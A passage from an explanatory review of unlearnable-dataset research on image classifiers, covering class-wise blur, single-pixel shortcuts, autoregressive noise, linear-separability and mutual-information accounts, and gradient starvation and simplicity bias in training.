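Sadasivan and colleagues also analysed a much simpler problem than classifying photographs, in which each data point x is a list of d numbers and its class y is either +1 or −1. The points have mean μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every coordinate, written x ~ N(yμ, I). The best classifier checks whether μᵀx is positive. Its boundary is flat, and its accuracy is Φ(‖μ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ has length 1, the accuracy is 84%.

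Now blur class y with the filter [a_y, 1, a_y], where a_y is between 0 and 0.5. This amounts to multiplying x by a matrix A_y that has 1 along its diagonal and a_y on either side of it. The blurred points follow the distribution

$$\tilde{x} \sim \mathcal{N}(yA_y\mu,\; A_y^2)$$

The eigenvalues of A_y are 1 + 2a_y cos(iπ/(d+1)) for i from 1 to d, which is the filter response from the example at d different frequencies. Before the blur, the classes differed only in their means. With two different filters, they also differ in how widely their points spread at each frequency. The best classifier for the blurred data uses this difference, and it chooses class +1 when

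$$x^\top A x + b^\top x + c > 0, \qquad A = A_{-1}^{-2} - A_{1}^{-2}, \qquad b = 2(A_{-1}^{-1} + A_{1}^{-1})\mu$$

where c is a constant that depends on the two filters. The first term makes the boundary quadratic. If both classes have the same filter, A and c are zero and the boundary is flat again.

The highest frequency alone shows how the quadratic term can mislead on clean data. Suppose the class means don't differ at this frequency, and the filters have a = 0.1 for class +1 and a = 0.4 for class −1. The filters shrink the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.8 for class +1 and 0.2 for class −1. The best rule for the blurred data is to choose class +1 whenever the value is more than 0.34 away from zero, which is right about 79% of the time. On clean data, both classes have a standard deviation of 1, so most points resemble those of class +1, the less blurred class. The rule assigns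 73% of the points in each class to class +1 and is right half the time. When the quadratic terms at many frequencies favor the same class, their sum can outweigh the real difference between the means.

Sadasivan and colleagues' main theorem gives an upper bound on the clean accuracy of the classifier that is best for blurred data. They add that for any nonzero μ and any filter for one class, some filter for the other class makes this accuracy lower than Φ(‖μ‖). A weak point in their argument is that it depends on conditions they meet by choosing a sufficiently large μ, although the claim is meant to hold for every nonzero μ. The conclusion is still correct, for a simpler reason. On clean data, the flat boundary is the only optimal one, and a quadratic boundary can't coincide with it, so any two different filters reduce clean accuracy.

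The theorem doesn't establish that the loss of accuracy is large. The upper limit on accuracy used in the proof is always above one half, the accuracy of guessing with two classes, so it can't show a collapse even for Gaussian data. In simulations with 100 dimensions, accuracy on clean data tended to be lower when the blur was heavier. The theorem also concerns the best possible classifier for the blurred data, and a network trained by gradient descent may not resemble that classifier.

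Li, Wang and colleagues used the same Gaussian model to vary how well the filter identified the class. Accuracy on clean data rose when they made the two classes' matrices more alike, and also when they let the matrix vary within a class. In this model, the harm therefore comes from the link between filter and label rather than from blurring itself.

### Is it the blur or the link with the class?

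Sadasivan and colleagues tested the same distinction on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. In one control, they blurred all ten classes with a single filter drawn with the same settings. In two others, they tested networks trained on CUDA images on blurred test images, using the filter of the correct class in one and that of the next class in the list in the other.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
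|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 94.66% |
| Same blur for all classes | Clean | 90.47% |
| Different blur for each class | Clean | 18.48% |
| Different blur for each class | Blurred with the matching filter | 99.91% |
| Different blur for each class | Blurred with another class's filter | 2.53% |

Blurring all the training images with the same filter lowered test accuracy by about four percentage points. That loss includes the effects of both the detail missing from the training images and the mismatch between blurred training images and sharp test images, so neither can explain a fall of 76 points. The control used only one filter, and a heavier one would presumably have lowered accuracy further, but hardly enough to account for the difference.

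With the matching filters, the networks did better than a normally trained ResNet-18 does on clean images. The blur was evidently a more reliable guide to the class than the objects are. The 2.53% result is the strongest evidence that the networks relied on it. As with the swapped pixels of Malhotra and colleagues, accuracy well below the 10% expected from guessing means that the networks followed the added cue even when the picture showed something else. (The last two rows are averages over three training runs in which clean accuracy was 21.34%, so they don't describe exactly the same networks as the third row.)

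Colour is not essential to the cue. When Sadasivan and colleagues converted both the blurred training images and the clean test images to greyscale, test accuracy was only 20.12%.

It is less certain that the networks used only the frequencies, because zero padding during the blur also darkens the image's border. In a uniformly bright image blurred with an average filter, an edge pixel is about 80% as bright as the interior if the 1 is in the centre of the filter. If the 1 is at the side, one edge of the image drops to about 41% of the interior's brightness. Which edge is darkest may therefore depend on the class.

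Li, Wang and colleagues built a detector that uses only the brightness of the four edges. It distinguished images blurred in this way from other kinds of unlearnable images with 88 to 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and above 99% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. Recognising that an image is blurred is easier than telling ten blurs apart, and random cropping often cuts off an edge during training. But the matching filters reproduce the dark borders as well as the change in frequencies, so the controls can't separate their effects. Repeating the controls with images whose borders mirror the nearest pixels would remove most of the darkening.

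### Other datasets and networks

Class-wise blur also works on datasets with more classes, although the results vary a good deal between research groups. These figures are for ResNet-18 with ordinary training:

| Dataset | Clean training data | CUDA, Sadasivan and colleagues | CUDA, Li, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.66% | 18.48% | 26.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.27% | 12.69% | 14.31% |
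| ImageNet-100 | 80.66% | 8.96% | 25.74% |

On ImageNet-100, Li, Wang and colleagues found almost three times the accuracy that Sadasivan and colleagues did. The filters are random, and the two groups trained differently. For example, Li, Wang and colleagues trained for 80 passes through the data, and Sadasivan and colleagues for 100. Neither the random filters nor the differences in training obviously explain such a large gap.

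*Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (Kim and Sandoval-Segura, 2024) describes the networks as learning relations between blurs and labels instead of informative features. As with the pixel on ImageNet, this description is somewhat too absolute, since both groups measured accuracy above 12% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%. A hundred random 3 by 3 filters are harder to tell apart than ten, which may make a network more likely to use the objects as well.

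The effect also occurs in networks other than ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, Sadasivan and colleagues reported 21.10% for MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network designed for phones, and 20.47% for the larger EfficientNetV2-S. DeiT, a vision transformer, reached 24.85%, so a network doesn't need convolutional filters to learn the cue. Li, Wang and colleagues reported 24.65% for VGG-16, 27.21% for DenseNet-121, and 21.34% for MobileNetV2, close to the earlier result.

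Pretraining on other images helps more with blurred images than it did with the single pixel. When Sadasivan and colleagues continued training a pretrained ResNet-18 on CUDA images, its clean accuracy was 42.42%, compared with 94.19% after continued training on clean images. Freezing the pretrained network and training only a new final layer on CUDA gave 48.22%. The frozen layers had learned nothing from CUDA, so if the final layer relied on the blur, the frozen layers' output must already have contained information about it.

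That is plausible, because pretrained networks encode information about how an image was processed. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) froze 47 pretrained networks and trained a linear classifier on each one's output to identify the processing. For some networks trained to match images with captions, the classifier identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time. It had to choose among six levels for compression and three each for sharpening and resizing, and the changes were often too subtle for people to notice.

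### Compression and sound

JPEG compression can replace the blur. It reduces file size largely by discarding fine detail, so different settings affect an image's frequencies differently. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They recompressed the training images, varying how often an image received its class's setting rather than a random one, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version.

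When the tie between class and compression setting was weak, accuracy on the original test images barely changed. As the tie became stronger, accuracy fell on these images and rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training set. About 45 classes shared each setting, so the network could use compression to narrow down the class but still had to recognise the object. In CUDA, however, the filter alone can identify the class. The stronger tie also made other properties, including the amount of resizing and the make of the camera, easier to read from the network's features. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the network had become sensitive to low-level traces in general, not just to compression.

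Gokul and Dubnov (2024) applied the idea to sound in *PosCUDA*. They filtered only a short stretch of each recording, and the class determined both the filter and where the stretch began. On one-second recordings of 35 spoken words, the weaker of their two settings reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on clean recordings from 90.52% to 7.14%. Filtering the whole recording at that setting left accuracy at 82.30%, so the position of the filtered stretch contributed a great deal to the cue. Accuracy was 99.8% when the test recordings had the matching filters in the matching positions, and very low when the classes' filters were swapped. A transformer was much less affected, with its accuracy on clean recordings falling from 66.80% to 60.77%.

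## Which properties make a pattern easy to learn

Convolutional networks learned a recoloured pixel, a blur and a filtered stretch of sound more readily than the objects or words they were supposed to recognise, although these patterns have little in common. The usual description of such cues suggests that networks prefer faint patterns that cover a small area. Other possibilities are that the pattern must repeat consistently within a class, be detectable from a weighted sum of pixel values, or be simple in some broader sense.

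### Size and area

Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured the average perturbation in several unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, trained ResNet-18 on most of the same datasets. These include Regions-4, which gives each quarter of the picture a faint tint that depends on the class, and autoregressive noise, which adds a faint texture that follows a different rule in each class.

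| Dataset | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 6.63 | 0.54 | 23.25% |
| Regions-4 | 1.72 | 0.03 | 10.32% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 1.49 | 0.03 | 24.56% sample-wise, 14.49% class-wise |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 1.07 | 0.68 | 15.35% |
| Autoregressive noise | 0.99 | 0.09 | 13.77% |

In ℓ∞, the single-pixel perturbation is about 22 times the usual limit of 8/255, and the blur is about 17 times the limit. In ℓ2, the single-pixel perturbation is smaller than error-minimizing noise, while the blur is more than four times as large as that noise. Accuracy is not clearly related to perturbation size in either norm. The accuracy for CUDA comes from Kim and Sandoval-Segura.

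Most unlearnable noise is faint because its makers want to hide it from people, so its faintness isn't evidence that networks learn faint patterns more easily. If they did, stronger noise should do less harm. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested limits on noise strength from 4/255 to 16/255 in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, using a type of noise they had designed. ResNet-18's clean accuracy stayed between 9.83% and 10.49%, so the fourfold difference in strength had little effect.

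With the blur, larger changes reduced clean accuracy more. When Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, clipped every change in CUDA to 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 24.74% to 87.45%, close to the 91.45% they got from clean training data. Clipping weakens the blur, but it mostly affects edges, where the changes are largest, so what remains is no longer the effect of a single filter. A lighter blur would be a cleaner test. Still, these results suggest that low amplitude doesn't make a pattern easier to learn, though networks can learn patterns despite it.

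Covering a smaller area doesn't make a pattern easier to learn either. When Wu and colleagues marked two pixels per image instead of one, accuracy was almost unchanged at 15.24%. It fell to 9.74% with three pixels and 9.71% with four. Regions-4 alters the entire image and also reduces accuracy to about chance.

"Local" could also mean that a network can detect the cue from a small patch of the image. The blur covers the whole picture but is local in this sense, since each output pixel depends on a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Regions-4 doesn't seem local in either sense. Its tint is much fainter than the ordinary variation within a photograph, so a network probably has to average over a large area to detect it.

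### Consistency within a class

Random noise does far more harm when all images of a class share one pattern than when each image has its own. But noise drawn separately for each image contains no information about the class, so the comparison mainly confirms that a cue must predict the label. It doesn't show how closely the pattern has to match from one image to the next.

Wu and colleagues tested this by relaxing the rules of One-Pixel Shortcut one at a time:

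| Pixel in the training images | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.01% |
| Place and colour fixed for the class, chosen by the search | 15.56% |
| Place fixed by the search, colour random | 46.22% |
| Colour fixed for the class, place varying | 85.34% |
| Place and colour fixed for the class, chosen at random | 50.67 ± 11.29% |

(The last row gives the mean and standard deviation of ten runs.)

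Fixing the pixel's position did much more harm than fixing its colour, which is surprising for a convolutional network. To test colour, Wu and colleagues gave each of the ten classes its own colour and, in each image, recoloured the pixel that differed most from it. Every image therefore had a conspicuous mark that identified its class. But photographs already contain many black and white pixels, so finding one somewhere in the picture is weak evidence that it was added. The same colour is much less likely to occur by chance in one particular place.

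The same reasoning may explain why the search did so much better than a random choice. The searched pixel's 15.56% is just over three standard deviations below the mean for random pixels. Both methods are equally consistent, since they give every image of a class the same pixel. But a random choice may put pale blue where many photographs show sky. The search avoids such matches, but its score combines the size of the change with its steadiness, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

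For a network to learn a cue, some rule has to connect the cue with the class, but the cue can vary a good deal between images. The networks of Malhotra and colleagues relied heavily on a pixel even when its position and colour varied around a class average.

### Linear separability

A weighted sum of the pixel values is one of the simplest rules for classifying images. Yu and colleagues tested whether such sums could classify the perturbations made by four existing methods, one of them in two versions. They subtracted each clean image from its altered version, labelled the difference with the image's class, and fitted a linear classifier. It classified between 91.5% and 100% of the perturbations correctly, including all of the error-minimizing noise. A linear classifier fitted to the clean images reached only 49.9%, so memorising the training examples doesn't explain the high scores.

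Separability could still have been a side effect of the way these methods work. Yu and colleagues therefore made separable noise without using a network or looking at any images:

1. Assign each class a different corner of a cube with 25 dimensions.
2. For each training image, draw a random point near its class's corner. Points of the same class form a cloud, and each cloud has its own random shape.
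3. Arrange the point's 25 coordinates in a 5 by 5 grid, enlarge each one into a block of 8 by 8 equal values, and crop the result to 32 by 32.
4. Scale the pattern down to an ℓ2 norm of about 1.30 and add it to the image.

If the cube is large compared with the clouds, a flat boundary can separate any two classes. The noise took less than three seconds to make for CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for error-minimizing noise on the same machine, and it worked about as well as noise from existing methods. ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 13.5% on CIFAR-10, from 74.8% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100, and from 79.7% to 11.0% on the first 100 classes of ImageNet. The accuracy of VGG-11, a shallower convolutional network, fell less on CIFAR-10, from 91.3% to 28.3%.

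A linearly separable pattern makes a dataset unlearnable only if it also survives the augmentation used in training. Yu and colleagues concluded that linear separability is sufficient, but another of their experiments shows that this is too strong. When they gave every pixel its own value instead of using blocks, the noise came from the same separable clouds, but networks trained with random crops and flips still did well on clean images. Shifting the picture by one pixel puts each of these values in the wrong place, whereas a block eight pixels wide still covers seven-eighths of its old position.

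Separability doesn't fully explain the effect of error-minimizing noise either. In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) exchanged perturbations between images of the same class. This left each perturbation and its label unchanged, so the perturbations were as separable as before. With the synthetic noise, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14.07% before the exchange and 13.59% after. With error-minimizing noise, it rose from 15.88% to 30.74%. Part of that noise's effect evidently depends on how it combines with the image it was made for.

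Ren and colleagues also proposed a measure of how well two classes of noise separate:

$$\frac{\sigma_i + \sigma_j}{d_{ij}}$$

Here σ is the average distance of a class's perturbations from their centre, and d is the distance between the two classes' centres. A lower score means better separation. Two classes with σ = 1 and centres 10 apart score 0.2. The measure is stricter than linear separability, because two long, thin clouds of perturbations side by side can have a high score even though a flat boundary separates them.

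One-Pixel Shortcut fits the linear account well. In the 2023 tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a linear classifier correctly classified at least 99.9% of the perturbations and all of the marked images. This is possible because the method searches only colours whose red, green and blue values are all 0 or 1. The three values add up to the maximum of 3 only in a pure white pixel, so a threshold just below 3 separates white marked pixels from nearly all others. For red, the same approach works with the red value minus the green and blue values. No such sum is highest or lowest at medium grey, because some colours always give a higher value and others a lower one.

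The variant with a fixed colour and a varying position is harder to reconcile with the linear account. Summing the red, green and blue changes over the whole image shows how the colour changed, wherever the pixel is. A linear classifier should therefore separate these perturbations fairly well, yet clean accuracy was still 85.34%. In the finished image, the photograph's own colours contribute far more to the sum than the altered pixel does. Because a network receives only the finished image, the separability of the perturbations is of limited use for predicting whether it will learn the pattern when the photograph obscures it.

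Neither Yu and colleagues nor Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested CUDA, but a weighted sum of pixel values is poorly suited to detecting blur. Suppose one image has stripes with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and another has 1, 0, 1, 0. Both have the same amount of fine detail, but a weighted sum that is above its plain-grey value for one image is equally far below it for the other. Measuring the amount of detail requires squaring the differences from grey or ignoring their sign. This is also why the best boundary in the Gaussian model of Sadasivan and colleagues is quadratic. A linear classifier might still get some information from the darkened borders or from overall changes in brightness.

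### A rule that no weighted sum can read

Autoregressive noise is a clearer counterexample, because researchers have measured its separability. "Autoregressive" means that each value is calculated from earlier ones. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) gave each class a set of eight random coefficients for each colour channel. For every training image, they filled the first two rows and columns of an empty grid with random numbers. They then moved a 3 by 3 window across the grid, calculating the ninth value in the window as a sum of the other eight, weighted by the coefficients. They removed the random rows and columns, scaled the pattern to an ℓ2 norm of 1, and added it to the image. No two images receive the same pattern, because the starting numbers differ, but all patterns in a class follow the same rule.

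A simpler version with single rows of numbers shows how a network can detect the rule. Suppose each value in class A is twice the previous one minus the one before that. A row starting with 1, 2 continues 3, 4, 5, and a row starting with 4, 1 continues −2, −5, −8. In class B, each value repeats the one two places earlier, so the same starts give 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 4, 1, 4, 1, 4. The filter [−1, 2, −1] outputs only zeros on class A rows, but it outputs 2, −2, 2 on the row 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. The filter [1, 0, −1] outputs only zeros on class B rows, and −2, −2, −2 on the row 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A convolutional network can therefore identify the class by applying both filters and averaging the absolute values of each filter's outputs.

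Flipping the sign of the starting numbers flips the sign of every number in the row. The new row still follows the rule, so it belongs to the same class. But a linear classifier's weighted sum also changes sign, so if it is high for one row, it is equally low for the other.

Perturbations can be effective without being linearly separable. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the noise in 2023, it classified only 39.58% of the training examples correctly, compared with 53.88% for clean images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached only 13.77% accuracy on clean ones. Kim and Sandoval-Segura confirmed that networks learn the rule behind the noise. Their ResNet-18 classified every test image correctly when they added noise from the right class, and none correctly when they added noise from the next class in the list. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues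 suggest that "simple" may describe effective perturbations better than "linearly separable".

Calling a pattern "simple" risks being circular if it only means that networks learn the pattern easily. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2022) avoid this by using a separate criterion. Before training on the altered images, they set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand and showed that it could classify their autoregressive noise perfectly. One-Pixel Shortcut also meets this criterion, since a linear classifier is enough. CUDA probably does too, because a blur, like autoregressive noise, changes how each pixel relates to its neighbours, and a few filters followed by an average could measure the difference.

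What counts as simple also depends on the network. Zhu and colleagues trained several kinds on the same autoregressive data:

| Network | Clean training data | Autoregressive noise | Error-minimizing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer fully connected | 56.15% | 56.75% | 32.50% |
| Three-layer fully connected | 62.12% | 62.02% | 28.54% |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 73.33% | 26.30% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 17.41% | 24.17% |
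| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 90.92% | 24.16% | 27.35% |

The noise had no noticeable effect on the fully connected networks, which lack filters that slide across the image and would have to learn the rule separately at every position. LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, has sliding filters but was only slightly affected, so the filters alone aren't enough for a network to learn the rule. The transformer learned it without relying on small sliding filters.

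The single pixel affects a broader range of networks, including LeNet-5. Wu and colleagues also varied the width of a WideResNet so that it had between 0.37 million and 146 million weights. Clean accuracy after training on marked images ranged from 14.74% to 21.75%, with no clear trend. The larger networks' extra capacity didn't make them less reliant on the pixel.

### Perturbations made with a linear classifier

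Liu and colleagues defend a version of the linear account despite the autoregressive counterexample. They propose that unlearnable data makes a deep network behave more like a linear one, whether or not the perturbations are linearly separable. This would limit the network's ability to learn complicated features of objects.

Their own method, Perturbation-Induced Linearization, needs only a linear classifier f. They train it on clean images and then adjust the perturbation δ of each image to minimise

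$$\lambda\, L_{CE}(f(\delta), y) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{KL}(f(x-\delta), u)$$

where λ is between 0 and 1 and no value in δ may exceed 8/255. The first term is small when the linear classifier can read the label y from the perturbation alone. The second is small when the classifier's prediction for x − δ is close to u, which gives every class the same probability. Subtracting δ from the image thus hides the features that a linear classifier would use and adds a cue in their place.

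Making the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took about 41 seconds, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimizing noise. With λ = 0.9, ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.70% to 2.11% on CIFAR-100. Almost all of the effect came from the added cue, since clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.12% with the first term alone and 90.71% with the second term alone.

Liu and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to test whether networks became more linear. This method makes adversarial examples by moving every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss, based on the slope at the original image. The more linear the network is, the better that slope predicts how the loss changes further from the image, so they took a large drop in accuracy as a sign of linearity.

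When their perturbations were in half of the training images, a step of 1/255 reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 89.73% to 45.33%. This drop was 16.4 percentage points larger than for a network trained only on clean images, whose accuracy fell from 87.69% to 59.69%. At the same step size, the seven other methods they tested also led to larger drops than clean training, by 9.6 to 25.4 points.

But this test measures sensitivity at least as much as linearity. A network whose output changes more steeply loses more accuracy for the same step, even if it is no more linear. Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest that this happened, since networks trained on their data responded more strongly to small input changes in almost every direction. Autoregressive noise caused one of the largest extra losses, 25.15 points, although a linear classifier can hardly use it to predict the class. The networks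 trained on half-altered data still classified about 90% of clean images correctly, so the test doesn't directly examine networks that had failed to learn the objects.

If the account is right, networks trained on One-Pixel Shortcut or CUDA would also lose more accuracy under this attack, but Liu and colleagues tested neither this way. The prediction is plausible for the pixel, which a linear classifier can use. The blur requires a quadratic boundary even in the simple Gaussian model, so a more linear network would be less able to use it.

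### Information shared with the clean image

Zhu and colleagues reject the linear account, in which the damage comes only from a cue that a linear classifier can read. They point out that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 data still reach over 30% clean accuracy, while deep networks can drop to about 10%. If the account were correct, linear classifiers should be harmed at least as much.

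Their alternative uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(Z,Z') = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\right]$$

The mutual information between two unrelated coin flips is zero, and between a coin flip and an exact copy of it, it is log 2, or about 0.69. Here, Z is the list of features that a network computes from a clean image just before its final layer, and Z′ is the same list for the altered version. The account predicts that the lower the mutual information between Z and Z′, the worse the network will do on clean images.

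Mutual information is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so Zhu and colleagues averaged estimates over one-dimensional projections. The average was 0.712 for clean training data, 0.675 for random noise, 0.640 for error-minimizing noise, 0.562 for autoregressive noise and 0.497 for their own noise, which they designed to lower mutual information. Across ten types of noise, the rank correlation between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy was 0.78.

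This correlation depends heavily on the two extremes, random noise and the noise designed for the purpose. Among the other eight types, it is only 0.57, which could easily be chance with so few points. Autoregressive noise, for example, has the lowest mutual information of the eight but only a middling effect on accuracy. A direct intervention is better evidence. When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty on mutual information to the method for making error-minimizing noise, clean accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%.

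They also prove an upper bound on the mutual information:

$$I(Z,Z') \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_Y[\log\det\Sigma_Y] + \tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e) + H(Z'|Z) + \text{error}$$

The matrix Σ_Y describes how much the features of altered images vary within class Y, and d is the number of features. H(Z′|Z) is the uncertainty about Z′ that remains once Z is known. The error is small if each class's features roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. Making the features of a class's altered images more similar lowers the first term. Consistency therefore matters again, but in the network's features rather than in the pixels, so it can apply to autoregressive noise.

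Zhu and colleagues treat H(Z′|Z) as constant for a given way of making the noise and training the network. But it may differ between two kinds of noise, so the bound need not be smaller for the kind with less variation within classes. A smaller bound also doesn't guarantee less mutual information.

The account doesn't depend on the size or shape of the perturbation, so it could cover both One-Pixel Shortcut and CUDA, although Zhu and colleagues' main comparison includes neither. It predicts that a network's features for a marked or blurred image reveal little about its features for the clean version, which is probably true because these networks classify the two so differently. But the measurement requires a network already trained on the altered data, so it describes the failure more than the pattern. Nobody could have used it before training to predict that a pixel in a fixed place would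 do so much more harm than one with a fixed colour.

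## Why gradient descent favours the easier cue

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure alone can favour one cue over another, even when both predict the label perfectly.

### Two features and one loss signal

Consider a linear classifier with two inputs and a label y that is +1 or −1. The strong feature always has the value y and the weak feature always has the value 0.1y, so either is enough to classify every example. The output is w₁ times the strong feature plus w₂ times the weak one, and both weights start at zero. Multiplying the output by the label gives the margin, m = w₁ + 0.1w₂, which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and gradient descent with small steps changes the weights at the rates

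$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 1 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 0.1 \times \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The fraction is the loss signal. It is the same for both weights, and it falls from 1/2 towards zero as the margin grows.

Each weight grows in proportion to the size of its feature, so w₂ is always a tenth of w₁. The weak feature is itself a tenth as large, so its contribution to the output, 0.1w₂, is a hundredth of the strong feature's. Solving the equations gives these values:

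| Time t | Loss signal | Strong feature's contribution | Weak feature's contribution | Weak feature's contribution if trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.17 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 4.53 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 6.84 | 0.07 | 2.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 9.13 | 0.09 | 4.57 |

A classifier trained on the weak feature alone would eventually become 99% confident. When the strong feature is also present, the classifier learns very little from the weak one, because it already classifies the examples correctly and the loss gradient is almost zero.

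If the strong feature were exactly zero at test time, the classifier would still predict the right class, but with low confidence. However, removing a cue from an image rarely sets the feature to zero. In an unmarked photograph, the pixel that carried the mark takes its colour from the scene, and the large weight multiplies that value. In the example, a strong feature of −0.01 cancels a weak feature of 0.1, and a more negative value reverses the decision.

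In this calculation, the size of a fixed pattern added to an image is its ℓ2 norm. The weight on each pixel value grows in proportion to the change in that value, so the pattern's contribution grows with the sum of the squared changes. In a CIFAR-10 image, a white pixel on black and class-wise noise of 8/255 have almost the same ℓ2 norm, so they would get almost the same head start. A linear classifier trained this way learns local patterns no faster than spread-out ones of the same norm, and it learns patterns with a smaller norm more slowly.

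### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In their version, the two features differ in frequency instead of size. Suppose one feature is in every example of a class and another is in only 10% of them, and neither occurs in the other class. They proved that, under certain conditions, when a network is 99.99% confident about examples with only the common feature, it is at most 72% confident about an example with only the rare one.

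They also showed that in a network with one hidden layer, an input's effect on the output grows faster the larger it already is. An early lead therefore tends to widen. If the strong and weak features from the example pass through separate hidden units and each starts with a contribution of 0.01, the weak feature reaches only 0.019 by the time the strong one reaches 5. In the linear classifier it would have reached 0.05.

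To test the idea on photographs, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every picture of a dog and darkened every picture of a cat. A network trained on these images correctly classified all test images altered the same way but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, where guessing gives 50%. They attribute this to the brightness change occurring more often than details such as whiskers. But the brightness change was also large and easy to detect with a weighted sum of pixel values, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

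In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two overlapping features of unequal strength in a simplified model of a very wide network. In a small demonstration, they trained a network on two curved groups of points. When they moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network ignored the vertical coordinate almost entirely. Longer training and several standard remedies for overfitting didn't change this.

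If the fading loss signal is the cause, preventing it from fading should help. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the margin from growing indefinitely. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in testing. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, where label noise limited even a perfect digit reader to 75%. On coloured images without digits, networks trained with and without the penalty both followed the colour, so the penalty had allowed the network to learn the digits in addition to the colour cue, rather than removing the cue.

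This supports the explanation, with two reservations. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty using the test conditions. Colour also predicted the training labels better than digit shape did, so a network would have had some reason to use colour even without gradient starvation.

### A strong feature that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the strong feature in the linear example has the wrong sign in 10% of cases. In these exceptions, a larger w₁ makes the error worse, so the loss signal grows. w₁ levels off near 2.2, where the pull of the exceptions balances that of the other examples. The exceptions keep the loss signal from vanishing, so w₂ continues to grow. After about 1,000 units of time, the weak feature outweighs the strong one, and the classifier gets every example right.

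The model eventually learns the weak feature in this case, but only because nothing else can account for the examples where the shortcut is wrong. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, added 298 inputs of random noise to a similar problem. Their shortcut was ten times as large as a perfectly reliable feature and was right 90% of the time. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model classified every training example correctly but under 40% of the test examples.

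The model had memorised the exceptions to the shortcut. Adding a copy of one exception's noise to the weights raises that example's margin by about 298 units, because the example has 298 noise values whose squares average 1. It changes another example's margin by only about 17 units in either direction, because unrelated noise values mostly cancel. With 100 exceptions, these changes combine to about 173 units, still well below 298. The model can therefore use the shortcut for most examples and noise for the rest.

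Puli and colleagues trace this to a known property of the logistic loss. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent tends towards the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest weights. A feature ten times as large needs a tenth of the weight for the same margin. They proved that this solution relies more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature when the shortcut is large enough and has few enough exceptions, and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen even without excess capacity, when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

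### Simple boundaries

A network can learn two features of the same size at different speeds. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, analysed data in which one coordinate is −1 for one class and 1 for the other. A second coordinate is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other. Either coordinate alone identifies the class perfectly, but the second averages zero in each class, so a linear classifier would get no consistent gradient towards using it. A network must form a boundary with two pieces, one on each side of zero, before the second coordinate becomes useful.

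Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. In one experiment, each example had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to identify the class. One coordinate needed a single linear piece, and the other 49 needed four each. The trained networks used only the simplest coordinate. Shuffling its values between examples reduced the networks' predictions to chance, while shuffling the other 49 made no difference. Networks relied on the simplest coordinate even when 10% of its values were uninformative and using it alone could give at most 95% accuracy.

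Shah and colleagues found the same effect with pictures when they placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a 1 above each photograph of a truck. The networks learned to classify the images by the digit and ignored the vehicle.

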